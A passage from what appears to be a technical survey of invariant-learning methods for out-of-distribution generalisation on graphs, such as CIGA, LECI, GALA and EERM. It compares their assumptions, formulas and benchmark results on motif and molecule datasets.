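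where $\tilde G_C$ is the subgraph that the network selects from another graph with the same label, and $s_C$ is a limit on size. The mutual information on the right is hard to compute, so CIGA estimates it by a contrastive loss, which compares one matching pair with $M$ subgraphs from other classes:

$$I(\hat G_C;\tilde G_C\mid Y)\approx\mathbb E\,\log\frac{e^{\phi(h,\tilde h)}}{e^{\phi(h,\tilde h)}+\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{\phi(h,h_i)}}$$

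Here $h$, $\tilde h$ and $h_i$ are the vectors that the network computes for the subgraphs, and $\phi$ measures the similarity between two vectors. The value is high if two subgraphs selected from house graphs resemble each other more than they resemble subgraphs selected from cycle and crane graphs.

Without the size limit, selecting the whole graph would also be a solution. Since the size of the motif is usually unknown, the second version drops the limit and adds the information in the remainder:

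$$\max\ I(\hat G_C;Y)+I(\hat G_S;Y)\quad\text{subject to the same agreement and}\quad I(\hat G_S;Y)\le I(\hat G_C;Y)$$

In the fully informative version of the motif problem, selecting the whole graph gives a total of 1.58 bits, because the remainder is empty. Moving the base to the remainder raises the total to 2.94 bits. The inequality prevents the network from swapping the two parts, because the base is less informative about the label than the motif is.

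Chen and colleagues prove that each version yields a predictor with the smallest worst-case loss, the first only if all invariant subgraphs have the same size. The proof assumes that the training environments are equally large and that the process that turns $C$ and $S$ into a graph is invertible. Their causal model also assumes that $C$ varies no more within a class than $S$ does:

$$H(C\mid Y)\le H(S\mid Y)$$

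where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains once the label is known. The last row of the table violates this assumption. Two graphs with the same label share a base more often than a motif, so CIGA too would select the base. It covers the partially informative case only as long as the shortcut is less reliable than the motif. A later paper by some of the same researchers, on a method called GALA, argues that some assumption of this sort is unavoidable when the environments are unknown.

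### LECI: removing what reveals the environment

Gui, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, take the opposite course and use environment labels. Their method, LECI, trains two additional networks. One tries to predict the environment from $\hat G_C$, the other tries to predict the label from the remainder $\hat G_S$, and the edge scores change so as to make both fail:

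$$\max_\theta\min_{\phi_E}\ -\mathbb E\log P_{\phi_E}(E\mid\hat G_C)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_\theta\min_{\phi_L}\ -\mathbb E\log P_{\phi_L}(Y\mid\hat G_S)$$

The parameters $\theta$ determine the edge scores, and $\phi_E$ and $\phi_L$ belong to the two opponents. Suppose the base is a wheel in one training environment, a tree in another and a ladder in a third. A base in $\hat G_C$ then reveals the environment, so the first condition removes it. But $\hat G_C$ would also satisfy that condition if it contained only a single wall of the house, or no edges at all. The second condition rules out both, because the rest of the house would remain in $\hat G_S$ and reveal the label.

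An experiment on GOOD-Motif with new bases confirms that both conditions are needed. Accuracy was 58.4% with neither, 62.1% with the label condition alone, 64.0% with the environment condition alone and 84.6% with both. When the size of the base changed instead, the environment condition alone reduced accuracy from 65.2% to 38.7%, close to random guessing, while using both conditions raised it to 71.4%.

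Under concept shift the base does predict the label, so the second condition cannot hold exactly. LECI then puts the environment condition first and, among the subgraphs that satisfy it, picks the one that leaves the least information about the label in the rest of the graph. Gui and colleagues prove that this recovers $C$ in both of the causal cases above, assuming that every part of the graph outside $C$ is associated with the environment. GOOD-Motif's own concept split seems to break this assumption. Its three training environments differ only in their pairing rates, and if the exceptions spread evenly, each base makes up a third of every environment. The base alone then carries no information about the environment, so it satisfies the environment condition. LECI also requires the motifs to be equally common in all environments. DANN, which uses similar adversarial training, has the same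 weakness.

To test the causal cases separately, the researchers built CFP-Motif. Its test graphs have a type of base that does not occur in training. In the fully informative version, the motif also determines the size of the base with probability 0.9 in training. In the partially informative version, the label determines the size instead. The table gives test accuracies averaged over three runs.

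| Method | New bases only | Fully informative | Partially informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.6 | 37.2 | 62.5 |
| IRM | 58.1 | 44.3 | 68.3 |
| DIR | 44.7 | 42.0 | 47.2 |
| GSAT | 68.2 | 51.6 | 61.2 |
| CIGA | 56.8 | 39.1 | 45.7 |
| LECI | 83.2 | 77.7 | 69.4 |

GSAT's results fit the theory, since it beats ERM everywhere except in the partially informative version. CIGA's results do not, since it scores 17 points below ERM in a case it was meant to cover. LECI leads clearly in the first two columns, but its one-point lead over IRM in the third means little because the standard deviations there are 7.5 and 10.4 points. LECI is also the only one of the four subgraph methods that uses environment labels, so its lead comes partly from those labels.

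### The original experiments

Wu and colleagues tested DIR on Spurious-Motif, their version of the motif problem with pairing probability $b$ and larger bases in the test graphs. Half of its 18,000 graphs are for training. The training graphs average 25 nodes and the test graphs 89. The validation set has no link between motif and base, so choosing models by their validation accuracy favours those that do not rely on the base, much as OOD validation does in GOOD. Miao and colleagues later ran GSAT on the same data with three different networks. The table gives test accuracies from both studies.

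| Network | Method | $b=0.5$ | $b=0.7$ | $b=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That of Wu and colleagues | ERM | 39.7 | 38.9 | 33.6 |
| | DIR without the variance term | 43.8 | 42.7 | 37.1 |
| | DIR | 45.5 | 43.4 | 39.9 |
| | GSAT | 53.3 | 56.5 | 53.1 |
| GIN | ERM | 39.9 | 39.0 | 38.6 |
| | GSAT | 52.7 | 49.1 | 44.2 |
| PNA | ERM | 68.2 | 66.4 | 61.4 |
| | GSAT | 68.7 | 64.4 | 57.0 |

Most of DIR's improvement over ERM comes from the swaps, and the variance term adds between one and three points. GSAT does considerably better on the same network. The largest effect in the table comes from PNA, a network that combines several ways of pooling the neighbours, which beats GIN by 23 to 28 points under ordinary training. It also beats every result of DIR and GSAT on the other networks, and adding GSAT to it makes little difference or lowers the score. Miao and colleagues call PNA's performance unexpected.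 Much of the difficulty of Spurious-Motif may therefore lie in recognising a motif within a larger graph, which a better network can do without any special objective.

Finding the motif more reliably does not guarantee more accurate predictions. Miao and colleagues used ROC-AUC to measure how well each method's edge scores rank motif edges above other edges. At $b=0.9$, DIR scored 49.1, no better than a random order. GSAT with GIN scored 72.0 when they trained it from scratch and 83.6 when they started from a network pretrained in the ordinary way. Yet the pretrained version predicted labels less accurately, at 39.7% against 44.2%.

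Chen and colleagues tested CIGA on their own versions of the motif problem. With a bias of 0.9, the second version of CIGA reached 63.4% accuracy, compared with 49.6% for ERM and 41.9% for DIR. ERM trained and tested on shuffled data reached 88.7%. When node features were misleading too, CIGA reached 54.3% and ERM 41.4%. Part of the improvement may again come from the architecture. ASAP, a pooling network trained with the ordinary loss, averaged 60.7% over all six settings, compared with 52.2% for ERM, 62.3% for the first version of CIGA and 67.9% for the second.

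There was much less room for improvement on real molecules, for which Chen and colleagues used three splits of DrugOOD. The scores are ROC-AUC times 100, and the last column again gives ERM on shuffled data.

| Split | ERM | DIR | CIGA, second version | ERM, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assay | 71.8 | 68.3 | 73.2 | 85.6 |
| Scaffold | 68.9 | 63.9 | 69.7 | 84.7 |
| Size | 66.7 | 60.4 | 67.8 | 85.8 |

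CIGA recovers only between 5% and 10% of the difference between ERM's two scores, and DIR does worse than ERM on all three splits. In the next comparison, CIGA also falls below ERM. On the assay split with OOD validation, Gui and colleagues report 72.2 for ERM, 70.5 for CIGA, 72.3 for GSAT and 73.5 for LECI.

### Two developments of 2025

All four methods assume that each edge belongs either to the motif or to the rest. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, object that a single atom or bond may contain both kinds of information. Their method, generative risk minimisation (GRM), generates a new graph instead of extracting part of the old one. An encoder assigns each node a random vector $z_i$, whose mean and spread depend on the input graph. Linear layers turn these vectors into new node features and into a weight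 for every *pair* of nodes,

$$\hat e_{ij}=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(f_e(z_i)^\top f_e(z_j)\big)$$

so the result has the same nodes as the input but can contain connections that the input lacks. The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_s+\alpha\,\mathcal L_r+\beta\,\mathcal L_d$$

$\mathcal L_s$ is the ordinary prediction loss on the generated graph. $\mathcal L_r$ consists of KL terms that keep the vectors and edge weights close to fixed distributions, much as in GSAT. $\mathcal L_d$ is the distance between each $z_i$ and a summary of influential nodes around it in the same domain. Wang and colleagues derive $\mathcal L_d$ from a bound on their objective and intend it to make $z_i$ less sensitive to the domain. Why it would do so is unclear, since it pulls each node's vector towards a representation of the node's own domain.

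GRM also lacks a safeguard that DIR has. If DIR selects only the motif, the second GNN receives no information about the base except through the selection itself. GRM instead computes new node features by message passing over the entire input graph. A motif node's features can therefore contain information about the base even if its edges to the base have zero weight, and only the training losses discourage this.

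The reported gains are mostly small. On Spurious-Motif, GRM scores 65.1% and GALA 64.5%, with no standard deviations given. DIR's scores on all four graph-level datasets are identical to those Wu and colleagues published in 2022, which suggests that the comparison combines numbers from different experiments. GRM can also classify nodes, by treating each node's neighbourhood as a graph. On Elliptic, a network of Bitcoin transactions, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) averages 88.0, against 71.8 for the next best method. On the five other node datasets, its average lead over the next best method is between 0.5 and 4.2 points.

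Sui, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification*, keep the extraction step but add a constraint on the shape of the extracted subgraphs. They are concerned about features that are irrelevant to the label but happen to be stable across all training environments. A method that compares only losses or representations has no reason to exclude such features. Their framework, UIL, therefore summarises the subgraphs of each class in each environment as a graphon, a function that gives the probability of an edge between any two positions in a graph. In practice, this is a matrix $\mathbf W$ of edge densities, which UIL estimates after arranging the nodes of all subgraphs by their edge scores. The structural loss compares these matrices between environments:

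$$\mathcal L_{str}=\sum_{y}\sum_{e,e'}\big\|\mathbf W^{y}_{e}-\mathbf W^{y}_{e'}\big\|_F$$

A second loss, similar to DIR's swaps, adds the vector of each extracted subgraph to the vectors of remainders from other graphs and penalises wrong predictions from the combined vectors. UIL infers the environments by clustering the remainders. It also learns what share of edges to keep, whereas DIR fixes that share in advance.

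On GOOD-Motif, adding the structural loss to UIL reduced the average distance between environments for the extracted subgraphs from 7.3 to 4.7, as intended. The distance was 7.9 for the subgraphs extracted by DIR, 12.4 for the complete graphs and 2.2 for the true motifs. It is less clear whether the loss also removes features that are stable but irrelevant. Sui and colleagues model such features as random edges with the same density in every training environment. With unlimited data, these edges would change all the matrices in the same way and leave the distances between them at zero. The loss could still penalise them in small samples, where the estimated densities fluctuate.

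Across seven splits of motif, digit and molecule data, UIL averaged 70.9 and ERM 66.1, while DIR, GSAT and CIGA all averaged less than ERM. The ERM scores for the motif and HIV data match those GOOD reports for concept shift, so these results are probably weak evidence of how the methods perform on new scaffolds or new bases.

### When the graph has no separable part

The constraint on shape explicitly assumes that the graphs of a class share one pattern, and CIGA's agreement and GSAT's invertibility rest implicitly on the same assumption. Sui and colleagues give the example of acidity, with –COOH as the pattern, but sulfonic acids are acidic without it. Rewarding similarity within the class "acidic" can therefore lead a method to merge or drop the less common pattern, unless the network learns similar vectors for both groups.

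A more basic difficulty is that the label may depend on the whole graph. An –OH group makes methanol mix freely with water, but octanol, which has the same group on a chain of eight carbon atoms, hardly dissolves. No small subgraph determines solubility here, because the group's effect depends on the size of the rest of the molecule. Miao and colleagues partly allow for this. They point out that the groups that reduce solubility range from a single chlorine atom to a cluster of ten carbons, and that several relevant groups may lie far apart in one molecule. GSAT therefore limits how much information the subgraph carries, but not its size or connectedness. It could in principle keep the entire molecule, but then it would filter nothing out.

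Graph size causes problems for these methods even when it is irrelevant to the label. DIR keeps a fixed share of the edges, so a larger molecule yields a larger subgraph, and a network that sums node vectors can still infer the size of the original. Wu and colleagues set this share to 80% in their experiment on HIV inhibition, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a small functional group determines the label. The experimental evidence on size is mixed. Chen and colleagues tested four molecule and protein datasets with shifts in graph size, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, for which 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. ERM averaged 0.20 and the first version of CIGA 0.29. By contrast, Gui and colleagues conclude from their motif experiments that subgraph methods are more sensitive to size than ordinary GNNs. On GOOD-Motif with larger test graphs, they report 56.6% for ERM, 51.9%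 for CIGA, 50.0% for GSAT and 43.1% for DIR.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some graphs cannot be divided into causal and spurious parts. In their example, each graph contains several copies of a motif that determines the label, and the spurious feature is whether the copies are connected in a line or a ring. Cutting the ring to remove the spurious pattern may also cut through a motif. They place such cases outside the scope of DIR and suggest separating the causal and spurious information within the network's internal representation instead. The theory of Chen and colleagues also permits this solution, since it allows $\hat G_C$ to have its own learned node and edge features.

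In a graph of a coloured digit, for example, every node has a colour, so no selection of edges can keep the shape and drop the colour. LECI therefore trains a filter to remove information about the environment from the node features before it selects edges. Its accuracy on GOOD-CMNIST is 51.8%, compared with 26.6% for ERM and 33.4% for the same subgraph network without LECI's additions. The filter alone gives 19.3%, so it helps only when combined with the other two conditions.

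Even where a separable part exists, the network may be unable to isolate it. Chen and colleagues note that if the encoder computes the same vector for the motif and for the motif plus a piece of the base, no training signal that relies on those vectors can remove the piece. Wu and colleagues add distances between nodes as input features to help DIR's encoder tell graphs apart. They also warn that DIR can only swap in remainders from the training data, and may fail on a star-shaped base if those data contain none. They propose adding plausible bases by hand, which requires the user to know in advance what might change.

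## Can a model learn what is invariant without being told the environments?

IRM, VREx, GroupDRO and LECI compare training environments, so they need to know which environment each example came from. Most graph datasets do not record this, and *GSINA* (2024) points to the high cost of labelling by hand. Metadata can stand in for environment labels, but *Improving out-of-distribution generalization in graphs via hierarchical semantic environments* (2024) warns that nothing guarantees the resulting environments are the right ones. Metadata can also divide the data too finely. *Learning Substructure Invariance for Out-of-Distribution Molecular Representations* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) notes that the HIV dataset has 19,076 scaffolds, about one for every two molecules, so treating each scaffold as an environment would leave far too little data to estimate its loss.

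### Inferring environments from the data

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced graph invariant learning (GIL) in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. According to *A Survey of Out-of-distribution Generalization for Graph Machine Learning* (2024), it was the first method to learn invariant graph representations from a mixture of unlabelled environments. GIL splits each graph into an estimated invariant subgraph and a remainder, as DIR does. A separate GNN turns the remainders into vectors, and each cluster of similar vectors becomes an environment. GIL then trains a predictor to perform consistently across the clusters. It runs the splitting and clustering jointly, so improving either should improve the other.

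In the motif problem, a correct split leaves the bases as remainders, and the clusters are wheels, trees and ladders. The base is constant within each cluster, so only the motif can predict the label there. But if a wrong split leaves the motifs as remainders, the clusters are houses, cycles and cranes, and a predictor that relies on the base is right on about 97% of the graphs in each. Its loss is the same in every cluster, so comparing the clusters doesn't reveal the mistake.

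MoleOOD, the method of Yang and colleagues, infers the environments before it trains the predictor. Its first stage uses two GNNs. An environment classifier reads a molecule *and its label* and outputs a probability for each of $k$ environments, where the user chooses $k$. A conditional GNN predicts the label from the molecule and the environment. Together they maximise

$$\mathbb E_{q(e\mid G,y)}\big[\log p(y\mid G,e)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(e\mid G,y)\,\|\,p(e\mid G)\big)$$

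The first term is high if knowing the environment makes the label easier to predict. The second keeps the classifier's probabilities close to a default, such as equal probabilities for all $k$ environments.

The second stage trains the final predictor $q_\theta(y\mid G)$, which does not receive the environment. Its loss for each molecule is

$$\Big|\log q_\theta(y\mid G)-\mathbb E_{p(e\mid G)}\big[\log p(y\mid G,e)\big]\Big|$$

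plus $\beta$ times the ordinary loss, averaged over environments. Suppose the conditional GNN gives the correct label a probability of 90% in one environment and 50% in another, and both environments are equally likely. The average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of 67%, and the loss pulls the predictor towards that value. Evidence that works in only some environments therefore counts for less.

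Yang and colleagues report that MoleOOD raises ROC-AUC by up to 5.9% over ordinary training of the same networks. On five of the six DrugOOD datasets, it also beat methods that use the benchmark's environment labels. This suggests that the supplied labels are not very useful, but it does not show that the environments it infers are the true ones.

*Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Causal Intervention* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2024) addresses node prediction and treats the environment as a hidden common cause of a node's surroundings and its label. Its example is a model that predicts whether a user likes basketball. In a made-up illustration of how a misleading correlation can arise, half the users come from a university network, where 90% have mostly young friends, and half from LinkedIn, where 20% do. Within each network, the age of a user's friends has no bearing on whether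 the user likes basketball.

| Share who like basketball | University | LinkedIn | Pooled | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users with mostly young friends | 60% | 20% | 53% | 40% |
| Other users | 60% | 20% | 24% | 40% |

In the pooled data, young friends seem to more than double the chance that someone likes basketball, because most users with young friends are at the university. The adjusted column instead averages the two networks with fixed weights of one half. This is the backdoor adjustment from causal inference:

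$$P(\hat Y\mid do(G))=\mathbb E_{p_0(E)}\big[P(\hat Y\mid G,E)\big]$$

Here $G$ is a node's ego-graph, $p_0$ gives the fixed weights, and $do(G)$ means setting the ego-graph independently of the environment. The CaNet method is not given environment labels, so it uses an estimator to assign each ego-graph to pseudo-environments. These determine which of several sets of message-passing weights, called experts, the GNN uses.

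CaNet thus assumes that the estimator can recover the relevant environments from the ego-graphs. If it only separated users with young friends from everyone else, the friends' age would not vary within either group. One group would then contain no users with young friends, and the adjustment would have to rely on an expert's extrapolation to them.

### Creating environments

Node datasets often consist of a single graph from a single source, in which case there may be no environments to infer. EERM (explore-to-extrapolate risk minimisation), which Wu, Yan and colleagues propose for this situation, creates artificial ones. It trains $K$ graph editors alongside the GNN and repeats three steps:

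1. Each editor adds or removes edges, which gives $K$ altered copies $G^1,\dots,G^K$ of the graph. The nodes keep their labels.
2. The GNN computes its loss $L$ on each copy and updates its weights to reduce $\mathrm{Var}_k[L(G^k)]+\beta\,\mathrm{Mean}_k[L(G^k)]$.
3. The editors update in the opposite direction, to increase $\mathrm{Var}_k[L(G^k)]$.

Adding an edge is a discrete choice with no gradient, so the editors learn by trial and error, with the variance as their reward. This favours changes that help the current GNN in some copies and hurt it in others. If the GNN relies on a fragile pattern of edges, the editors can raise the variance by breaking that pattern in one copy and strengthening it in another. The GNN can then lower the variance only by relying on something else.

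Wu and colleagues support this with an example in which a model predicts a paper's sub-area from its venue and citation index. They prove that the variance of the loss is smallest only when the venue has weight 1 and the citation index has weight 0. This result requires the venues to vary between environments too. If only the noise in the citation index varied, a model that ignored both features would also have the same loss in every environment, which is one reason to include the mean loss.

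EERM does not use environment labels. Instead, it assumes that the editors' changes preserve the true label and resemble the shift at test time. The editors' reward enforces neither assumption, and removing the neighbours that determine a node's label is an effective way to raise the loss in one copy. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Distribution and Label Consistency for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, make a similar objection about molecules, where a small edit can change the chemical properties while the training label stays the same. Their method, DLG, rewards edited graphs whose vectors resemble those of real graphs with the same label, which helps only if the vectors reflect the change in properties.

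Methods that recombine parts of graphs have a related problem. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) calculate what DIR's swaps do if the network has mistaken the base for the invariant part. Suppose the motif matches the label in 75% of the training graphs and the base in 85%. After the swaps, the base still matches in 85%, but the motif matches in only 50%, which is chance level for two classes, so the artificial data contain no evidence that the motif is the invariant part.

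### Two processes, one dataset

Better editors or better clustering would not solve the basic problem behind these failures. Chen and colleagues show that two processes with different invariant parts can generate exactly the same training data.

Suppose there are two equally common classes of graph, "active" and "inactive". Active graphs usually have a house as their motif and a wheel as their base, while inactive graphs usually have a cycle and a tree. The motif and base are independent given the label. In one process, the motif is invariant and matches the label 80% of the time in both environments, while the base matches it 90% of the time in environment 1 and 70% in environment 2. In the other process, the motif and base swap these percentages. The table shows what the active graphs look like if the two environments are equally large.

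| Active graphs | Motif invariant: env. 1 | Motif invariant: env. 2 | Motif invariant: pooled | Base invariant: env. 1 | Base invariant: env. 2 | Base invariant: pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House and wheel | 72% | 56% | 64% | 72% | 56% | 64% |
| House and tree | 8% | 24% | 16% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Cycle and wheel | 18% | 14% | 16% | 8% | 24% | 16% |
| Cycle and tree | 2% | 6% | 4% | 2% | 6% | 4% |

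Environment labels make the two processes easy to tell apart, because houses make up 80% of the active graphs in both environments of one process, but 90% and 70% in the other. Without the labels, only the pooled columns remain, and they are identical. Any algorithm therefore learns the same thing from both processes, whatever its architecture or loss and however many graphs it receives.

Suppose that in the test data the invariant part still matches the label 80% of the time, but the spurious part matches only 10% of the time. A network that relies on the motif is right on 80% of the test graphs if the motif is the invariant part and on 10% if the base is. These figures are reversed for a network that relies on the base. A network that guesses whenever the motif and base disagree is right 45% of the time in both cases, which is worse than always guessing.

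Inferring the environments doesn't solve this. Suppose a method groups the training graphs by whether the base matches the label. The motif then matches the label in 80% of each group, so it looks invariant. Grouping by whether the motif matches the label makes the base look invariant instead, and the pooled data provide no basis for choosing between the two groupings. MoleOOD's environment classifier takes the labels as input, so it could learn either one.

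### What GALA assumes instead

Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions that rule out such cases. *Variation sufficiency* requires the spurious part's relation to the label to differ between at least two training environments. If the base matched the label 90% of the time in every training environment, even environment labels would not reveal that it was spurious.

*Variation consistency* concerns which part is more closely tied to the label. In the table's first process, the base is the more reliable part in environment 1 and the motif in environment 2, and this is what makes the pooled rates equal. The assumption requires the order to be the same in every environment. (The formula that Chen and colleagues give, $H(C\mid Y)\neq H(S\mid Y)$, says only that the two differ, which is true in both environments of the example. Their explanation makes clear that they mean a constant order.)

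These two assumptions still don't identify the invariant part. Suppose the motif matches the label 80% of the time in both environments, while the base matches it 90% of the time in one and 85% in the other. The pooled rates are 80% for the motif and 87.5% for the base. The pooled data would be the same if the base were invariant at 87.5% and the motif matched the label 85% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. In both cases, the base is more reliable in every environment and both assumptions hold. The pooled data therefore show which part is more reliable on average, but not whether that part is invariant.

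GALA (graph invariant learning assistant), the method of Chen and colleagues, needs a further assumption about a second network, called the assistant. GALA usually trains the assistant by ERM and divides the training graphs according to whether the assistant classifies them correctly. Suppose the motif matches the label in 80% of the graphs and the base matches it in 90%. An assistant that relies on the base is right on 90% of the graphs. The active graphs it classifies correctly all have a wheel and those it gets wrong all have a tree, but 80% of each group contain a house.

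GALA then looks for subgraphs that agree *between* the two groups:

$$\max\ I(\hat G_C;Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat G_C\in\arg\max I(\hat G_C^{\,p};\hat G_C^{\,n}\mid Y)$$

where $p$ marks graphs that the assistant classifies correctly and $n$ those that it gets wrong. Two active graphs picked at random share a base 82% of the time and a motif only 68% of the time, so CIGA, which compares such pairs, prefers the base. If one graph comes from each of GALA's groups, they still share a motif 68% of the time but never share a base.

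In practice, GALA pulls each graph's representation towards those of graphs that have the same label but get a different prediction from the assistant, and pushes it away from those of graphs that have a different label but get the same prediction. Chen and colleagues prove that GALA finds the invariant subgraph if all such subgraphs have the same size and if, for a given label, the spurious parts of the two groups have no information in common. That last condition replaces environment labels, and it means that an ordinary network must make its mistakes where the spurious feature misleads it. If the base were invariant and merely easier to learn, GALA would discard it by the same steps.

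The theory is also less convincing when the motif is more reliable than the base. An assistant that relied on the motif would separate houses from cycles, and agreement between the groups would then favour the base. Chen and colleagues argue that the assistant learns both features in this case and that the motif remains the solution. Their experiments with three-class artificial graphs cover both situations. The column headings show how strongly each part is linked to the label.

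| Method | Motif 0.8, base 0.6 | Motif 0.8, base 0.7 | Motif 0.8, base 0.9 | Motif 0.7, base 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.3 | 75.7 | 51.4 | 42.7 |
| Subgraph network with ERM | 83.8 | 83.1 | 53.4 | 38.3 |
| MoleOOD | 49.9 | 49.9 | 38.5 | 34.8 |
| GIL | 83.5 | 82.7 | 51.8 | 40.1 |
| CIGA | 84.0 | 83.2 | 57.9 | 43.6 |
| GALA | 84.3 | 83.7 | 76.4 | 72.5 |
| Oracle | 84.7 | 85.4 | 84.3 | 78.4 |

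When the motif is more reliable, a subgraph network with ordinary training is almost as accurate as GALA. When the base is more reliable, as in the last two columns, GALA is 23 and 34 points more accurate than that network. GIL never does much better than the plain subgraph network, so its inferred environments seem to add little. MoleOOD does far worse, but it breaks molecules into chemical substructures, which may not suit artificial motifs. The experiment confirms that GALA works when its assumption holds, since the stronger feature in the last two columns is spurious by construction.

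The true data-generating process is unknown for real molecules. Across six DrugOOD splits, GALA outscored ERM by 0.8 to 3.8 points, while GIL scored below ERM on four splits and MoleOOD did so on five.

### Prototypes and stable distributions

More recent methods try to avoid environments altogether. In February 2025, Shen, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization*, started from the loss

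$$-I(z;y)+\beta\,I(z;e)$$

where $z$ is the vector that represents a graph. The second term penalises information about the environment $e$, so computing it requires environment labels. Their method, MPHIL, replaces it with $-\beta\,I(z;\mu^{(y)})$, which rewards similarity to a prototype $\mu^{(y)}$, a typical vector for the graph's class.

MPHIL multiplies the node vectors by learned scores between 0 and 1, pools them into one vector for the graph and scales it to length 1. Each class has several prototypes, which move gradually towards the vectors of the graphs assigned to them. MPHIL gives a new graph the class of its most similar prototype. One loss draws graphs towards the prototypes of their own class, and another separates the prototypes of different classes.

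The assumption here is that whatever the graphs of a class have in common is invariant. Several prototypes help with classes such as acids, whose members can be acidic because of different groups of atoms, but they do not help with a shortcut that most members share. If nearly all training graphs with a house also contain a wheel, a prototype for "house with wheel" fits them well.

In Shen and colleagues' comparison, MPHIL had the best score on nine of 11 splits. On GOOD-HIV with new scaffolds it scored 74.7, against 69.6 for ERM. With a single prototype per class, its score fell to 62.1, so MPHIL depends heavily on having more than one. GALA scored below ERM on three of six DrugOOD splits. For one of them, the EC50 split by size, Chen and colleagues had reported 61.6 for ERM and 64.3 for GALA, while Shen and colleagues report 65.2 and 63.7. Most of the reversal comes from ERM's higher score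 in the later comparison.

*Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (October 2025) replaces environment labels with the assumption that the causal subgraph varies less between environments than the rest of the graph does. Its method, IDG, needs training data from several environments but no labels for which environment each graph came from.

Without labels, IDG cannot measure this variation directly, so it uses the length (norm) of the subgraph's vector as a substitute. In experiments with ordinary GNNs, these norms were smaller on OOD graphs and shrank further as the researchers rewired more edges at random. The proposed explanation is that a trained network amplifies only a few directions in its input, and unfamiliar inputs mostly point elsewhere. IDG's subgraph extractor therefore minimises

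$$\text{prediction loss}-\lambda_1\log\|H_Z\|_2+\lambda_2\,\mathcal L_{\text{comp}}$$

where $H_Z$ is the vector of the extracted subgraph $Z$ and $\mathcal L_{\text{comp}}$ pushes the edge scores towards 0 or 1.

This argument has gaps. According to the theorem behind IDG, the causal subgraph shifts less than *any* alternative, but a single edge in GOOD-Motif looks the same everywhere and shifts even less. The prediction loss has to rule out such uninformative choices. A small norm is also a sign of inputs unlike the training data, but IDG computes the norms on the training data. A wheel that occurs in thousands of training graphs is familiar, so there is no obvious reason for its norm to be small.

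The ablation results suggest that the norm helps somewhat. Removing it lowered accuracy from 77.8% to 76.1% on GOOD-Motif with new bases and from 55.3% to 49.6% on coloured digits. The extracted subgraphs contained 44% of the true motif edges with the norm and 40% without it. ERM scored 53.5% and 27.8% in the same accuracy tests, so most of the improvement came from other parts of IDG. The exact figures are uncertain, because in the main results IDG scored 82.5% and ERM 63.8% on what appears to be the same motif split.

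### Causal adjustment without an environment estimator

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) return to node prediction in *CGRL*. They argue that dividing a graph into environments can introduce artificial shifts and that CaNet does not control how the classes are arranged in the network's internal representation. On the Cora citation network, they tracked the mutual information between representations and labels during training. For both a GCN and CaNet, the mutual information levelled off without a distribution shift but kept oscillating when the test nodes had lower degrees than the training nodes.

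Their method, published in March 2026, averages over ego-graphs, which are observable, where CaNet averages over environments:

$$P(Y\mid do(Z))=\mathbb E_{P(G_v)}\big[P(Y\mid Z,G_v)\big]$$

Here $Z$ is a node's representation and $G_v$ is its ego-graph. The formula assumes a causal graph in which the environment can affect the representation only through the ego-graph. Holding the ego-graph fixed therefore blocks the environment's influence, so the formula can be used without knowing the environment.

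However, estimating the right-hand side requires data in which the same representation occurs with different ego-graphs. A GNN computes the representation from the ego-graph, so each ego-graph has only one representation, apart from random noise added in training. The formula includes combinations of representation and ego-graph that the data do not contain, and a model has to fill them in.

In practice, CGRL relies on a second assumption, that nodes of the same class share a causal mechanism. One part of its loss minimises the squared distance between representations of same-class nodes, and another keeps different classes apart. CIA-LRA also aligns nodes of the same class, but gives more weight to pairs that are likely to differ in their spurious features. Without such weighting, alignment does not remove a spurious feature that most nodes of a class share.

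### When environment labels are not enough

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, June 2026) examines the opposite situation, where the environments are known and the data determine the invariant feature uniquely, but finding it may take too long. The paper studies general numerical data, not graphs.

In their construction, the label depends on the input $Z$ only through one hidden combination of a few of its many coordinates. A spurious feature is added to the input,

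$$W^e=\mu^eY+\text{noise}$$

where $\mu^e$ differs between environments. Two environments are enough. An exhaustive search can score every candidate direction by how well it predicts the label, minus a penalty if its relation to the label changes between environments. The hidden combination has the highest score, and the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But the number of candidates grows exponentially. Choosing four features out of 20 allows 4,845 possibilities, and choosing 40 out of 200 allows about $10^{42}$.

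Zhou and colleagues prove that any polynomial-time algorithm that reliably recovered the hidden direction would also solve a sparse-recovery problem, which involves finding a few relevant features among many. Their hardness result depends on the assumption that this problem is hard, and it concerns the worst case. In this construction, the spurious feature is easy to detect because its covariance with the label changes between environments. The hard part is finding the predictive combination at all, so the theorem is less relevant to removing a known shortcut than the paper's title suggests.

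The paper also identifies structural conditions that make recovery tractable. One is that spurious features' correlations with the label change detectably between environments, while invariant features' correlations stay the same. A user with environment labels can check this condition by computing each feature's correlation with the label in every environment.

How much the environments differ turns out to matter more than how many there are. In a linear model where the environments differ only in how the label affects the spurious features, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

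$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal E|\,\gamma^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of invariant dimensions, $|\mathcal E|$ the number of environments and $\gamma$ a measure of how much the spurious features vary between environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the data required, and doubling the variation cuts it to a quarter, provided that the variation affects every spurious direction. Without variation, no amount of data is enough, which agrees with the variation sufficiency requirement.

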